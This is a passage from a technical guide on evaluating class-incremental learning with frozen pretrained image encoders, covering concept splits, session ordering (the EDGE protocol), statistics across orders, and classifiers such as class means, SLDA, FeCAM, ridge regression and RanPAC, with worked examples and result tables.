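The change in the kind of concept did matter in a companion test without shared concepts. Training part of the last block on the animals gave 77.37% accuracy on them. Training the last two blocks raised this to 83.10%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 57%. Pretrained features thus fit animals less well when the known concepts include none, and a completely frozen encoder cannot correct that. Dividing the vocabulary by meaning makes confusion between old and new concepts less likely but requires features that fit a wider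 range of concepts.

The style-changing split instead tests whether the system can recognise an old concept in a new photograph. In a simple baseline that put the old and new classifiers' scores side by side, each shared concept had two scores. Averaging them gave 40.40% accuracy on the shared concepts, and taking the higher one gave 69.60%. An electric guitar may get a high score from the classifier trained on electric guitars and a low one from the other, so averaging lowers the score for the correct concept.

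LVIS splits its vocabulary by rarity. This suits many applications, since users often need to add things that few people photograph. However, rare concepts tend to have few test images, which makes their scores noisy, and they probably appear in few captions in the encoder's pretraining data. A low score on them could come from novelty, lack of data or weak features. A useful control is to include some common concepts among the new ones and give them equally few training images.

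Choosing by date means taking concepts newer than the encoder's pretraining data, which guards against pretraining overlap without retraining an encoder. This restricts the vocabulary, because new products appear every month but new kinds of animal rarely do. The test set can also become outdated, since the same concepts may no longer be new for an encoder with more recent pretraining data.

### A third group of concepts for tuning

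Every method has settings to choose, such as the number of training steps or the balance between old and new concepts. If the tester chooses them based on accuracy on the new concepts, the final score partly reflects that choice. Wu and colleagues' settings raised accuracy on the new concepts from 52.67% to 82.40% with the same data and network.

Tuning on held-back images of each new concept helps, but it only shows that the settings suit those concepts. The usual claim is that a method will work on concepts nobody has thought of yet. Testing that claim requires a third group of concepts, used for choosing settings and never for the final score.

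Mei, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *FALCON*, built their evaluation this way. Their system learns a concept such as "white-eyed vireo" from a single photograph and a few sentences that relate it to concepts it already has. They divided each vocabulary into three groups and used them in order:

1. The system learned the base concepts from images and questions about them.
2. With those concepts fixed, the researchers trained the part that works out new concepts. It practised on base concepts as if they were new, and the researchers used the validation concepts to choose the best version.
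3. They taught the chosen version the test concepts, one at a time, and scored its answers to questions about them.

| Dataset | Base | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200, species | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| CUB-200, species and the groups they belong to | 211 | 83 | 72 |
| GQA (everyday scenes) | 89 | 6 | 10 |
| CLEVR (coloured 3D shapes) | 10 | 2 | 3 |

A score on three test concepts can depend on which three are chosen, so Mei and colleagues made four different splits of CLEVR and averaged the results.

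Setting concepts aside for tuning leaves fewer known concepts, which can reduce accuracy. When Mei and colleagues halved the base species in CUB-200 from 100 to 50, accuracy on the test concepts fell from 81.33% to 76.32%.

The standard streams on CIFAR-100 use all 100 names and leave none for tuning. One solution is to tune on the known concepts. In the few-shot stream, the tester can start with 45 of the 60 known concepts and teach the other 15 in three practice sessions of five. After choosing the settings, the tester starts again with all 60 and keeps the settings fixed during the eight real sessions. Tuning on a different dataset also works, provided its images and session sizes are similar.

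### Known concepts that change appearance

All of these divisions except the style-changing one assume that a concept looks the same throughout the run. Zhang and colleagues built Stage-Bench, a benchmark of 18,895 images covering 200 concepts from ten domains, in which each concept has an early and a late form. A butterfly appears first as a larva and later as an adult, and a car first intact and later damaged. The system learns the early form before the late one and has to give both the same name.

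To measure what happens to the early form, they compare accuracy on it just after the system learned it (a_start) with accuracy at the end of the run (a_end), and average over concepts:

within-concept forgetting = mean of max(0, (a_start − a_end) / a_start)

All the methods used the same pretrained CLIP model. SimpleCIL, which classifies with class means on top of a frozen encoder, lost 58.61% of its initial accuracy on the early forms by this measure, more than any other method tested. At the end it recognised 18.11% of early forms and 28.13% of late ones. A single class mean probably cannot lie close to both a caterpillar and a butterfly. The researchers' own method, which stores the early form and predicts the late one from it, lost 7.48% and reached 56.44% accuracy on both forms together. It uses labels for the two forms during training.

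Between a concept's first and last tests, its late form arrives and the candidate list grows, up to 200 names, so the measure mixes two effects. Some of the 58.61% would have occurred even if no concept had changed. Running the same stream without the late forms would show how much.

Giving both forms of a concept one label and teaching them together did not solve the problem either. In 20 ordinary sessions, SimpleCIL finished at 18.77% and MOS, the best of the eight methods tested, at 36.34%, so part of the difficulty comes from the variety within each concept. A tester whose concepts change, such as crops over a season, should include both forms in the test set and report their results separately.

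### How many orders there are

After choosing the new concepts, the tester has to decide which come first. Suppose N concepts arrive in K sessions of M concepts each. The order within a session makes no difference, because the system receives all of that session's images together. The number of different orders is therefore

N! / (M!)^K

Six concepts can be split into three ordered sessions of two in 720 / 8 = 90 ways. For nine concepts in three sessions of three, there are 1,680 ways, and for 100 concepts in ten sessions of ten, there are about 10^92.

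According to Lai and colleagues, papers most commonly use three to five random orders of the new concepts and report the mean and standard deviation of the results. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Anchoring for CLIP-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) uses one fixed order for its main results and adds a supplementary test of five random orders on ImageNet-R. *Miles* (2026) reports only small fluctuations across five orders, drawn with random seeds 1994 to 1998, and concludes that its method is robust to order.

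### The exhaustive six-concept experiment

To find out what a small sample of orders misses, Lai and colleagues took the first six concepts of CIFAR-100 and of ImageNet-R, divided each set into three sessions of two, and trained every method on all 90 possible orders. They compared the range of final accuracy across all 90 orders with the range from three random orders, generated with the customary seeds 0, 42 and 1993. The table shows results for L2P, which learns extra inputs, and RanPAC, which fits a classifier to random projections of a frozen network's features.

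| Benchmark and method | All 90 orders (%) | Three random orders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, L2P | 71.83–92.50 | 83.83–87.33 |
| CIFAR-100, RanPAC | 98.50–98.83 | 98.67–98.83 |
| ImageNet-R, L2P | 57.75–83.42 | 68.98–75.40 |
| ImageNet-R, RanPAC | 90.91–96.26 | 93.05–95.19 |

Sampling three orders can only understate the full range of accuracy, but for L2P the gap is very large. On CIFAR-100, its full range is 20.7 points, while the sampled range is 3.5. From the sampled figures, a reader would expect at least 83% accuracy from L2P, but an unlucky order lowers it to 72%. RanPAC hardly depends on order on CIFAR-100, where its full range is equivalent to two test images out of 600.

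Lai and colleagues conclude that random sampling gives a biased mean and severely underestimates the variance. Their criticism of the mean is too strong, because an average over randomly drawn orders is unbiased, although any single draw of three can be too high or too low. Part of the problem with the variance comes from the formula. They describe the usual practice as dividing the sum of squared deviations by three, the number of orders, which underestimates the variance by a third on average and can be corrected by dividing by two.

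They also calculate that, for 100 concepts, a tester would need about 20,000 random orders to be 95% sure of knowing the mean to within ten points. That many would be enough, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random draws, gives the same guarantee with only 185, however many orders exist. Even 185 is conservative, because the inequality allows for scores anywhere between 0% and 100%. If scores vary from order to order with a standard deviation of five points, the mean of three orders has a standard error of about three points.

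Sampling random orders works much less well for finding the extremes. Three random orders have only a 27% chance of including one from the worst tenth, and it takes 29 to raise that chance to 95%. To learn how badly a system can do, a tester has to search for bad orders deliberately.

### Easy, random and hard orders

The protocol that Lai and colleagues propose, called EDGE, uses three orders, two of which are deliberately extreme. It scores each order by the similarity of neighbouring sessions:

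S = K / ((K − 1)N) × the sum of sim(c, c′) over all pairs with c in one session and c′ in the next

Here sim(c, c′) is the similarity of two concepts. The method has the following steps:

1. Encode the name of every concept with CLIP's text encoder and compute the cosine similarity of each pair of names.
2. For the hard order, group similar concepts into the same session and place dissimilar sessions next to each other, so that S is low. Apples and pears arrive together.
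3. For the easy order, spread similar concepts over different sessions and place similar sessions next to each other, so that S is high.
4. Draw one more order at random.
5. Run all three and report the lowest and highest accuracy, the mean and the standard deviation.

Building such an order for 100 concepts takes about half a second. On the six-concept test, EDGE found a range of 72.83% to 92.00% for L2P on CIFAR-100, almost the full range. On ImageNet-R, it found 66.31% to 77.54%, which is less than half the full range but wider than the range from random orders. For RanPAC, it did no better than three random orders.

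Putting apples and pears in different sessions is the easy case, even though it invites inter-task confusion, because Lai and colleagues found that another effect is stronger for most methods. When a session differs greatly from the one before, training changes the weights more and disturbs what the system learned earlier. They support this with a proof that starts from a result on linear models trained in sequence, and with the six-concept data, in which most methods did better on orders with a higher S. The relation does not hold for every method, so an order that is hard by this definition is only a good guess at a method's worst case.

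With a frozen encoder, a classifier's final accuracy can depend on the order of the new concepts, unless it classifies by class means. Testing many orders takes little compute, because the tester can reuse the stored features and retrain only the classifier.

Lai and colleagues also ran full-size benchmarks, where nobody can know the true range. The table gives the lowest and highest final accuracy.

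| Benchmark and method | Three random orders (%) | Easy, random and hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, L2P | 82.93–84.48 | 81.67–84.62 |
| CIFAR-100, RanPAC | 90.32–90.87 | 90.25–90.87 |
| CUB-200, L2P | 66.18–68.56 | 59.75–76.00 |
| CUB-200, RanPAC | 89.34–89.75 | 89.31–89.90 |
| ImageNet-R, L2P | 71.10–71.43 | 71.02–72.37 |
| ImageNet-R, RanPAC | 77.27–77.32 | 75.97–77.65 |

The effect is largest on the bird benchmark, CUB-200, where L2P's range grows from 2.4 points to 16. On the other two benchmarks, the extra spread is at most two points. Order can also change how methods rank. Under random orders on CUB-200, RanPAC averaged 89.49% and MOS 89.08%. Between the hard and easy orders, MOS ranged from 87.69% to 90.16%, giving it a higher best case than RanPAC but a lower worst case.

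The strongest evidence that EDGE finds real extremes is a separate test of L2P on 600 random orders of CUB-200. Only six gave lower accuracy than the hard order (58.5%), and none gave higher accuracy than the easy order (72.3%). However, the easy order scored 76.00% in the table above, which suggests that something besides order also affects the score, such as the random start of training.

EDGE relies on concept names, so it works less well where names don't describe appearance well. Lai and colleagues measured the rank correlation between name similarities and image similarities on two medical collections. It was 0.59 for grades of eye disease, whose names include "moderate" and "severe", and 0.28 for skin lesions. After a language model expanded each name into a short visual description, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.65. A tester who has the images can instead compute similarities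 directly from the encoder's class means.

The order of datasets can affect accuracy more than the order of concepts within one dataset. *PatchAdaNet* (2026) presented five small datasets, including handwritten digits, clothing and photographs, in four orders. Depending on the order, average accuracy ranged from 26.7% to 66.6% for a convolutional network and from 52.1% to 67.6% for a vision transformer. A stream that combines datasets therefore needs a separate test of how their order affects the results.

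### What six concepts cannot show

The 90-order experiment is convincing evidence that three random orders can miss most of the range, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the range is in a realistic run.

In a six-concept test, each concept accounts for a sixth of the score, so one confused pair can lower the result sharply. With 100 concepts, the effects of such confusions partly cancel out. L2P's range on CIFAR-100 is 20.7 points with six concepts, while its easy and hard orders differ by about three points with 100. The true range with 100 concepts is probably somewhat wider than three points, but nothing suggests that it is close to 20.

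The choice of the six concepts also matters. CIFAR-100 lists its concepts alphabetically, so the first six run from "apple" to "bed". When Lai and colleagues repeated the test with six concepts chosen at random, L2P's best case rose from fourth among six methods to first, and EASE's fell from third to last. A ranking from one set of six may therefore not hold for another set or for the full vocabulary.

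The test sets are also small. The ImageNet-R scores of L2P and RanPAC are all consistent with a test set of 187 images, in which case RanPAC's range of 5.35 points would be a difference of ten images.

The lowest and highest scores are safer to report than limits calculated from a standard deviation, which suit a roughly normal distribution. Lai and colleagues describe the scores as nearly normal, but they ran their normality tests after transforming the accuracies. For L2P on CIFAR-100 the transformation was roughly a twelfth power, which means that the original scores were clearly lopsided.

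### Comparing two methods across orders

If two methods run on the same orders, the tester can compare them order by order. *MedCL-Bench* (2026) covers biomedical text, but its procedure applies directly to images. It ran every method on the same eight orders, calculated confidence intervals by resampling the orders, and tested differences between methods with a paired sign-flip test. If two methods are equally good, the difference between them on any order is as likely to be positive as negative, so the test goes through all 2^8 = 256 combinations of signs and counts how many give an average difference at least as large as the observed one.

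The number of orders limits what this test can detect. With eight orders, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. With five it is 2/32, or 0.06, so even a method that does better on all five orders cannot reach the usual 5% level. Reaching that level takes at least six orders, and comparing several methods takes more.

### What to fix and what to report

Before the first run, the tester should fix the following and keep it the same for every method:

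1. The vocabulary, as a file that lists every name in its exact spelling and marks it as known, tuning or new. A random seed alone is not enough, because it reproduces an order only with the same code.
2. The division in plain numbers: known concepts, sessions, concepts per session and training images per concept. For a few-shot stream, the file should also identify the individual training images.
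3. The rule for choosing the new concepts, with the pretraining-overlap result for each.
4. The settings of each method, chosen on the tuning concepts, and the measure that the tester used to choose them.
5. The orders. Six to ten random ones are a reasonable minimum, plus one easy and one hard order.

The report on the results should then include:

1. Accuracy on known and new concepts separately after every session, with the number of test images. A harmonic mean can combine the two, but it should not replace them.
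2. The score that a system would get if it kept the known concepts and learned nothing. This is its accuracy before the first new session, multiplied by the known concepts' share of the test images.
3. The result of a joint classifier on the same division.
4. The mean and standard deviation over the random orders only, with the easy and hard results beside them. Including the extremes changes the standard deviation completely. For L2P on CUB-200, it is 0.99 points over three random orders and 6.68 over the EDGE orders.
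5. The spread from training the same order several times, which shows how much of the variation has nothing to do with order.

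## Training a classifier on frozen image features

Once the encoder is frozen and the order of the concepts is set, the classifier is the main part left to train, and its design can determine the result. Janson and colleagues found a 66-point gap between class means and a trained output layer, and the classifier's design accounted for all of it.

To see where such a gap comes from, suppose an encoder produces only two numbers per image instead of several hundred. A system learns otters in session 1 and beavers in session 2, from two photographs each.

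| Photograph | Feature |
|---|---|
| Otter A | (1, 0) |
| Otter B | (1, 1) |
| Beaver A | (0, 1) |
| Beaver B | (0, 2) |

### A softmax layer trained on new images only

The usual output layer of a neural network keeps a weight vector w_c and a number b_c, the bias, for each concept c. For an image with feature φ, the concept's score is o_c = w_c·φ + b_c. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

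p_c = exp(o_c) / Σ_j exp(o_j)

Training raises the probability of the correct name. Each step changes the weights of every concept on the list:

w_c ← w_c + η(y_c − p_c)φ

Here y_c is 1 for the correct name and 0 for all others, and η is the step size. The weights of the correct name move towards φ. The weights of every other name move away from φ, in proportion to the probability that the layer gave that name. In session 2 the correct name is always "beaver", so every photograph moves the otter weights away from its features, and there are no otter photographs to move them back.

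Suppose the otter weights start at (1, 1) and the beaver weights at (0, 0), with no biases and a step size of 1.

1. Before session 2, otter B scores 2 for otter and 0 for beaver, so the system names it correctly.
2. Beaver A scores 1 for otter and 0 for beaver, which gives "otter" a probability of 0.73. The step subtracts 0.73 × (0, 1) from the otter weights and adds it to the beaver weights. They are now (1, 0.27) and (0, 0.73).
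3. Beaver B gives "otter" a probability of 0.28. After this step the weights are (1, −0.30) and (0, 1.30).
4. Otter B now scores 0.70 for otter and 1.30 for beaver, and the system calls it a beaver.

The encoder has not changed, and its features still separate the animals, because the first number is 1 for both otters and 0 for both beavers. The system now misclassifies otter B because its features resemble the beavers' in the second number. In general, a training step on a new image φ lowers an old concept's score on an old image φ′ by ηp_c(φ·φ′), and this product is usually positive when the two images look alike.

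Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, froze pretrained networks to study the classifier alone. Freezing stops the features from drifting but leaves two sources of forgetting. Training on new concepts changes the weights for old ones, and it sets the new weights without comparing them with old images. After five sessions of two concepts each on CIFAR-10, the lengths and biases of the weight vectors were clearly out of balance for the last two concepts, which favours those names for any image. Smaller sessions make forgetting worse. In experiments by Shanahan and colleagues, a plain layer that learned CIFAR-100 one concept at a time ended at 1.0% accuracy, the same as guessing.

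A tester can prevent damage to old weights by masking, or updating only the weights for the correct name. Lesort and colleagues found that masking helped most when the layer scored images by angle alone, ignoring the length of the weight vectors. But masking also removes the training signal that a beaver is not an otter. On CORe50, a collection of 50 household objects filmed in different surroundings, an ordinary linear layer trained on all the data at once reached 76.29% accuracy. The masked version averaged 27.25%, and its results varied widely between runs.

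In *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) mix artificial features of old concepts with the new ones, so that old concepts still influence the gradient updates. They group each concept's frozen features into clusters, store the mean and variance of each cluster, and draw the artificial features from these. After ten sessions on CIFAR-100, an adapter and classifier trained on the mixture reached 37.06% accuracy. Classifiers built from averages and sums avoid the problem because they take no gradient steps.

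### Nearest class mean

The simplest of these compares the test feature with each class mean by angle. With n_c training images for concept c:

μ_c = (1/n_c) Σ φ, and the answer is the c with the highest cos(φ, μ_c)

Some implementations use ordinary distance instead of the angle. To add a concept, the system averages the concept's features and changes nothing else. In the example, the otter mean is (1, 0.5) and the beaver mean is (0, 1.5). Otter B is 0.5 from the otter mean and 1.12 from the beaver mean, so the system still names it correctly.

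Under Euclidean distance, the class whose mean μ_c is nearest to the feature vector φ is the one with the highest score μ_c·φ − ½‖μ_c‖². This score is linear in φ, with weights μ_c and bias −½‖μ_c‖², like the score of a softmax layer. Both classifiers therefore draw linear boundaries, but they set the weights differently.

A mean describes a concept well if the features of the concept's images form one compact cluster. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (Yi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds several local centres per concept and combines an image's similarity to the overall mean with its similarity to the nearest centre. The method is designed for encoders that keep training, whose features can spread into bent shapes. With a frozen encoder, a single mean can also describe a concept poorly when one name covers both caterpillars and butterflies.

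Classifying by class means also treats every direction in the feature space as equally informative. McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *RanPAC*, found that the ImageNet-R class means from a pretrained vision transformer were strongly correlated. Classifying the training images by these means gave 64% accuracy, and correcting for the correlations raised it to 75% with the same features.

### Means with one shared covariance

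A covariance matrix describes how far features scatter in each direction and which numbers vary together. In the example, the second number varies among photographs of the same animal and the first does not, so a difference in the first number is better evidence of which animal a photograph shows. Linear discriminant analysis uses this information through one matrix Σ shared by all concepts, because it assumes that each concept's features scatter in the same way around their mean.

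Hayes and Kanan (2019), in *Lifelong Machine Learning with Deep Streaming Linear Discriminant Analysis*, applied a version that learns from one image at a time, known as SLDA, to features from a deep network:

score_c = μ_cᵀΛφ − ½μ_cᵀΛμ_c, with Λ = [(1 − ε)Σ + εI]⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small shrinkage constant, 0.0001 in their experiments. Without shrinkage, the matrix may have no inverse, as in the example, where Σ has a variance of 0 for the first number and 0.25 for the second.

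With ε = 0.1, the variances become 0.1 and 0.325, so a squared difference in the first number counts about three times as much as one in the second. A new image at (0.6, 1.2) has a squared distance of 0.65 to the otter mean and 0.45 to the beaver mean, so nearest class mean classifies it as a beaver. Weighting by Λ changes the distances to 3.11 and 3.88, so the image is classified as an otter.

When a new concept arrives, the system adds its mean and updates Σ with the deviations of the new images. This update slightly shifts the scores of old concepts, which Hayes and Kanan describe as gradual forgetting at most. They also tested a variant that keeps Σ fixed after the first batch, so its Σ depends on which concepts came first.

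The published update is not quite independent of order either. It multiplies each new squared deviation by t/(t + 1), where t counts all images so far. The exact formula uses the number of images of that one concept. A tester can avoid the discrepancy by storing the sum G = Σφφᵀ over all N images and computing the covariance at the end:

Σ = (G − Σ_c n_c μ_c μ_cᵀ) / N

Most of the evidence that the shared covariance matrix helps comes from comparisons with class means alone. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) compared the two on four text datasets, using features from a pretrained language model. On the Banking dataset, class means scored 71.10%, the shared covariance 89.09%, and joint training 91.36%. Across the four datasets, the shared covariance closed between 86% and 93% of the gap between class means and joint training. The benefit may be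 larger or smaller for image features.

### Means with a covariance for each concept

The scatter of "zebra" probably differs from that of "chair", since chairs come in many designs. A classifier can give each concept its own matrix Σ_c and choose the concept with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to that concept's scatter:

D_c(φ) = (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

FeCAM is the best-known method of this kind in continual learning, and Wang and colleagues include a version for 512-dimensional CLIP features among their baselines. Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) is similar but also corrects for the overall size of each concept's scatter. Adding a concept adds one mean and one matrix and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

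A covariance matrix estimated from n images can show variation in at most n − 1 directions. With 512-dimensional features, five images leave at least 508 directions with an estimated variance of zero, and even the 500 training images per concept in CIFAR-100 leave at least 13. In both cases the matrix has no inverse. Shrinkage makes it invertible by replacing Σ_c with (1 − ε)Σ_c + εI, which gives every direction some variance.

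The value of ε matters a great deal. In a direction where the training images happened not to vary, the variance becomes ε. With ε = 0.0001, a test image that differs by only 0.1 in that direction adds 0.1² / 0.0001 = 100 to the squared distance, which may outweigh all the useful evidence. With ε = 1, the scatter estimate has no effect and the classifier becomes nearest class mean with ordinary distance. A tester should choose ε on the tuning concepts, using the same number of images per concept as the real run.

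A shared matrix needs fewer images per concept because it pools images across concepts, but it fails in the same way when the total number of images is small. Lesort and colleagues fitted both classifiers to random subsets of CORe50, using 512-number features and ε = 0.0001. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training images in total | Class means | Shared covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.81 | 17.30 |
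| 200 | 40.71 | 30.23 |
| 500 | 56.52 | 17.71 |
| 1,000 | 63.20 | 60.14 |
| All | 71.51 | 78.55 |

Accuracy with the shared covariance fell 12 points when the number of images rose from 200 to 500. The drop is probably a numerical effect. When the number of images is close to the number of feature dimensions, some directions have tiny estimated variances, and inverting the covariance matrix turns them into huge weights. Stronger shrinkage should reduce the drop. With plenty of images, the shared covariance overtook class means and was seven points more accurate.

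Comparisons of shared and separate matrices give conflicting results. *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning* (2026) compares several classifiers on the same fixed features from a network not pretrained on images. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 20 sessions.

| Classifier | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet-Subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared covariance (SLDA) | 45.3 | 30.8 | 39.7 |
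| Covariance per concept (FeCAM-style) | 39.4 | 19.3 | 11.2 |
| Ridge regression | 37.8 | 5.5 | 33.0 |

The paper's explanation is that separate matrices need more data than each concept provides. But in *SPARS* (2026), QDA beat the shared matrix by 17.75 points in average incremental accuracy on CIFAR-10. The encoder in that experiment kept changing, which may distort each concept's scatter differently, and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per concept. For a frozen encoder with few images per concept, the shared matrix is the safer default.

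### Ridge regression on running sums

Ridge regression treats naming as the prediction of numbers. Each image has a target vector y with a 1 for its correct name and 0 for every other name. The classifier is the weight matrix W that minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights:

Σ ‖Wᵀφ − y‖² + λ‖W‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives an exact solution, without any gradient steps:

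G = Σφφᵀ, C = Σφyᵀ, W = (G + λI)⁻¹C

With 512-number features, G is a 512 × 512 matrix summed over all images. C has one column per concept, the sum of that concept's features. The penalty λ also guarantees that the inverse exists. For a test image, the system computes Wᵀφ and picks the name with the highest value.

When a session arrives, the system adds the new images' contributions to G, appends a column to C for each new concept, and solves for W again. It doesn't need to reprocess old images, because their target for a new name is 0, so they contribute nothing to its column. The example uses λ = 1, with each matrix written row by row.

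1. The otters give G = [2 1; 1 1] and an otter column of (2, 1). Solving with G + I = [3 1; 1 2] gives otter weights of (0.6, 0.2).
2. The beavers add [0 0; 0 5] to G, which becomes [2 1; 1 6]. Their own column is (0, 3).
3. The matrix to invert is now [3 1; 1 7], and its inverse is [7 −1; −1 3] / 20.
4. The otter weights become (0.65, 0.05), and the beaver weights are (−0.15, 0.45).

Otter B scores 0.70 for otter and 0.30 for beaver, and the classifier also names the other three photographs correctly. The beaver photographs lowered the otters' second weight here too, from 0.2 to 0.05, but the otter photographs still contribute to G and C, which limits the change.

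If the beavers come first, the beaver weights after session 1 are (0, 0.5). Adding the otters gives the same G and C as before, so the final weights are also the same.

Other target values slightly change what must be stored. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Branch is What You Need for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning*, use −1 instead of 0 for wrong names. Every old image then has a target of −1 for a new concept, so they also store the sum of all features so far and use its negative as the starting value of the new column.

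Ridge regression favours concepts with many images, because each column of C is a sum, not an average. In a few-shot stream with 500 images for each known concept and five for each new one, the new concepts tend to get low scores. *Non-Forgetting Knowledge Allocation with Bi-level Competition for Class-Incremental Learning* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a variant called AIR that corrects this by weighting each concept.

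### RanPAC's random projection

A linear classifier can only separate concepts with flat boundaries. RanPAC gives ridge regression more flexibility by first expanding each feature:

h = max(0, Rᵀφ)

R is a matrix of random numbers that the system draws once and never trains. McDonnell and colleagues usually expand to 10,000 numbers and then apply ridge regression to h instead of φ. The max operation sets negative values to zero, so each number in h depends nonlinearly on a combination of features, and a flat boundary in the larger space can be curved in the original. Without this operation, a linear classifier on h is still a linear classifier on φ, and they found no improvement however large the expansion.

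The table gives the final accuracy, in per cent, from tests of each component on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. In the first three rows, the encoder is completely frozen and the system learns in ten sessions. The last two rows are for joint training on all the data.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB (birds) | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 83.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 | 37.7 |
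| Ridge regression | 87.0 | 67.6 | 86.8 | 62.2 |
| Ridge regression after projection | 89.0 | 71.8 | 88.7 | 66.0 |
| Softmax layer, joint training | 87.9 | 72.0 | 88.7 | 51.7 |
| Whole network, joint training | 93.8 | 86.6 | 90.5 | 86.9 |

Ridge regression scores between two and 25 points higher than class means, and the projection adds another two to four. On cars, both ridge classifiers learned in sequence and still beat the softmax layer trained on all the data at once. A joint softmax layer is therefore not an upper limit for other kinds of classifier, and testers should use a joint classifier of the same kind to measure how much is lost by learning in sequence.

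### When the order makes no difference

G and C are sums over images, so the order in which the images arrive doesn't change them. After every session, ridge regression therefore has the same weights as if it had been trained jointly on all the concepts taught so far. Tan and colleagues credit ACIL, a method from 2022, with the first proof of this for continual learning. The same argument applies to class means, per-class covariances, and a shared covariance computed from exact sums.

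Accuracy on earlier concepts still falls as the candidate list grows, but by the same amount as in joint training.

Each image must have the same feature whenever the system processes it, and freezing the weights does not always ensure this. The batch normalisation layers in many networks update their running averages of the inputs in training mode, even when every weight is fixed. Random cropping also changes the features from one pass to the next. First-session adaptation, which trains a few extra parameters on the first batch before freezing them, makes all later features depend on which concepts came first.

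The other condition is that λ, or ε for a covariance, must be the same. McDonnell and colleagues choose λ again after each session. A system that stores no images can only validate on images from the current session, so the final λ can depend on which concepts came last. Hu and colleagues choose it once, on the first batch, so their value can depend on which concepts came first. Fixing the value in advance on tuning concepts removes the dependence on order, and the joint classifier should use the same value.

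Hu and colleagues ran nine benchmarks with two divisions of the concepts, one into equal sessions and one with half the concepts in the first session. Class means had the same final accuracy under both divisions on all nine benchmarks. The final accuracy of ACIL, which applies ridge regression to randomly expanded features, differed by at most 0.04 points, probably because of rounding. RanPAC, which they ran with first-session adaptation, differed by three points on ObjectNet (45.41% and 48.40%), where the first session had either 20 or 100 concepts.

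A quick check is to train the classifier twice on the stored features, in different orders, and compare the final weights. If they differ by more than rounding error, λ may have changed or the sums may contain mistakes. Repeating the check with freshly computed features can catch changes in the encoder.

### What each classifier stores

The table lists what a system must store to add the next concept, for 512-number features at four bytes per number. The last row assumes features expanded to 10,000 numbers.

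| Classifier | Per concept | Shared by all concepts | Total for 100 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax layer | 513 numbers (2 KB) | nothing | 0.2 MB |
| Class means | 513 numbers (2 KB) | nothing | 0.2 MB |
| Means, shared covariance | 513 numbers (2 KB) | 262,144 numbers (1 MB) | 1.3 MB |
| Means, covariance per concept | 262,657 numbers (1 MB) | nothing | 105 MB |
| Ridge regression | 512 numbers (2 KB) | 262,144 numbers (1 MB) | 1.3 MB |
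| Ridge regression after projection | 10,000 numbers (40 KB) | 100 million numbers (400 MB) | 404 MB |

The 513 values are either a mean vector and an image count or a weight vector and a bias. Both kinds of large matrix are symmetric, so storing half of each is enough. Storing RanPAC's random matrix would add 20 MB, but the system can regenerate it from a random seed.

Storing a separate covariance matrix for each concept takes more memory as the vocabulary grows, so Hayes and Kanan rejected this approach. The matrices for ImageNet's 1,000 concepts would take about 1 GB. RanPAC's large matrix has a fixed size, so it takes less memory than separate covariances once the vocabulary exceeds about 380 concepts.

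The features of all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images take 102 MB. Separate covariances take slightly more than that, and RanPAC takes about four times as much. On a benchmark of this size, a tester who wants to save memory could keep every feature and refit a joint classifier after each session. Compact summaries are more useful when there are many images per concept, or when the rules forbid keeping data about individual images.

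### A comparison on CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP

Hu and colleagues compared several of these classifiers in 2026. They used CLIP for their main tests, then DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels, and SigLIP, which was trained on captioned images, as CLIP was. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, with ten concepts per session. Aircraft contains 100 aircraft models, and UCF101 contains human actions.

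| Encoder and benchmark | Class means | ACIL | RanPAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 76.63 | 83.73 | 83.18 |
| CLIP, Aircraft | 48.09 | 56.68 | 60.28 |
| CLIP, Cars | 86.85 | 87.48 | 89.98 |
| CLIP, UCF101 | 85.68 | 97.54 | 96.82 |
| DINOv2, CIFAR-100 | 88.10 | not run | 83.58 |
| DINOv2, Aircraft | 37.23 | not run | 79.81 |
| SigLIP, CIFAR-100 | 74.34 | not run | 79.85 |
| SigLIP, Aircraft | 69.76 | not run | 66.31 |

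With CLIP, ACIL beat class means on all nine benchmarks, by margins from 0.6 points on Cars to 12 points on UCF101. RanPAC beat ACIL on six of the nine. Both use a random expansion followed by ridge regression, so RanPAC's extra adaptation in the first session probably explains much of the difference.

The ranking changes with the other two encoders. Class means beat RanPAC by 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 with DINOv2 and by 3.5 points on Aircraft with SigLIP, but RanPAC beats class means by 43 points on Aircraft with DINOv2. A result for one encoder is therefore weak evidence about which classifier to use with another.

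The comparison has some limitations. RanPAC's features are not purely frozen, because it adapts them in the first session. Adapting to only ten concepts may have harmed it on CIFAR-100 with DINOv2, since the researchers' own method, which also uses a random projection, reached 91.98% there. Their method scored highest in every row of the table, but they ran all the competing methods themselves, used one order of concepts for the main results, and did not include SLDA or FeCAM.

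On Cars, a complete run took 1.5 minutes with class means, 1.6 with ACIL and 6.5 with RanPAC. DualPrompt, which trains additional inputs to the encoder, took 49 minutes and was less accurate than all three.

### Distinctions that the features lack

Every classifier described here takes only the feature as input, so none of them can separate two animals with the same feature. RanPAC's projection does not help, because it maps identical features to identical expanded features. Animals with nearly identical features are almost as hard to separate, because the variation between photographs of one animal is then larger than the difference between animals.

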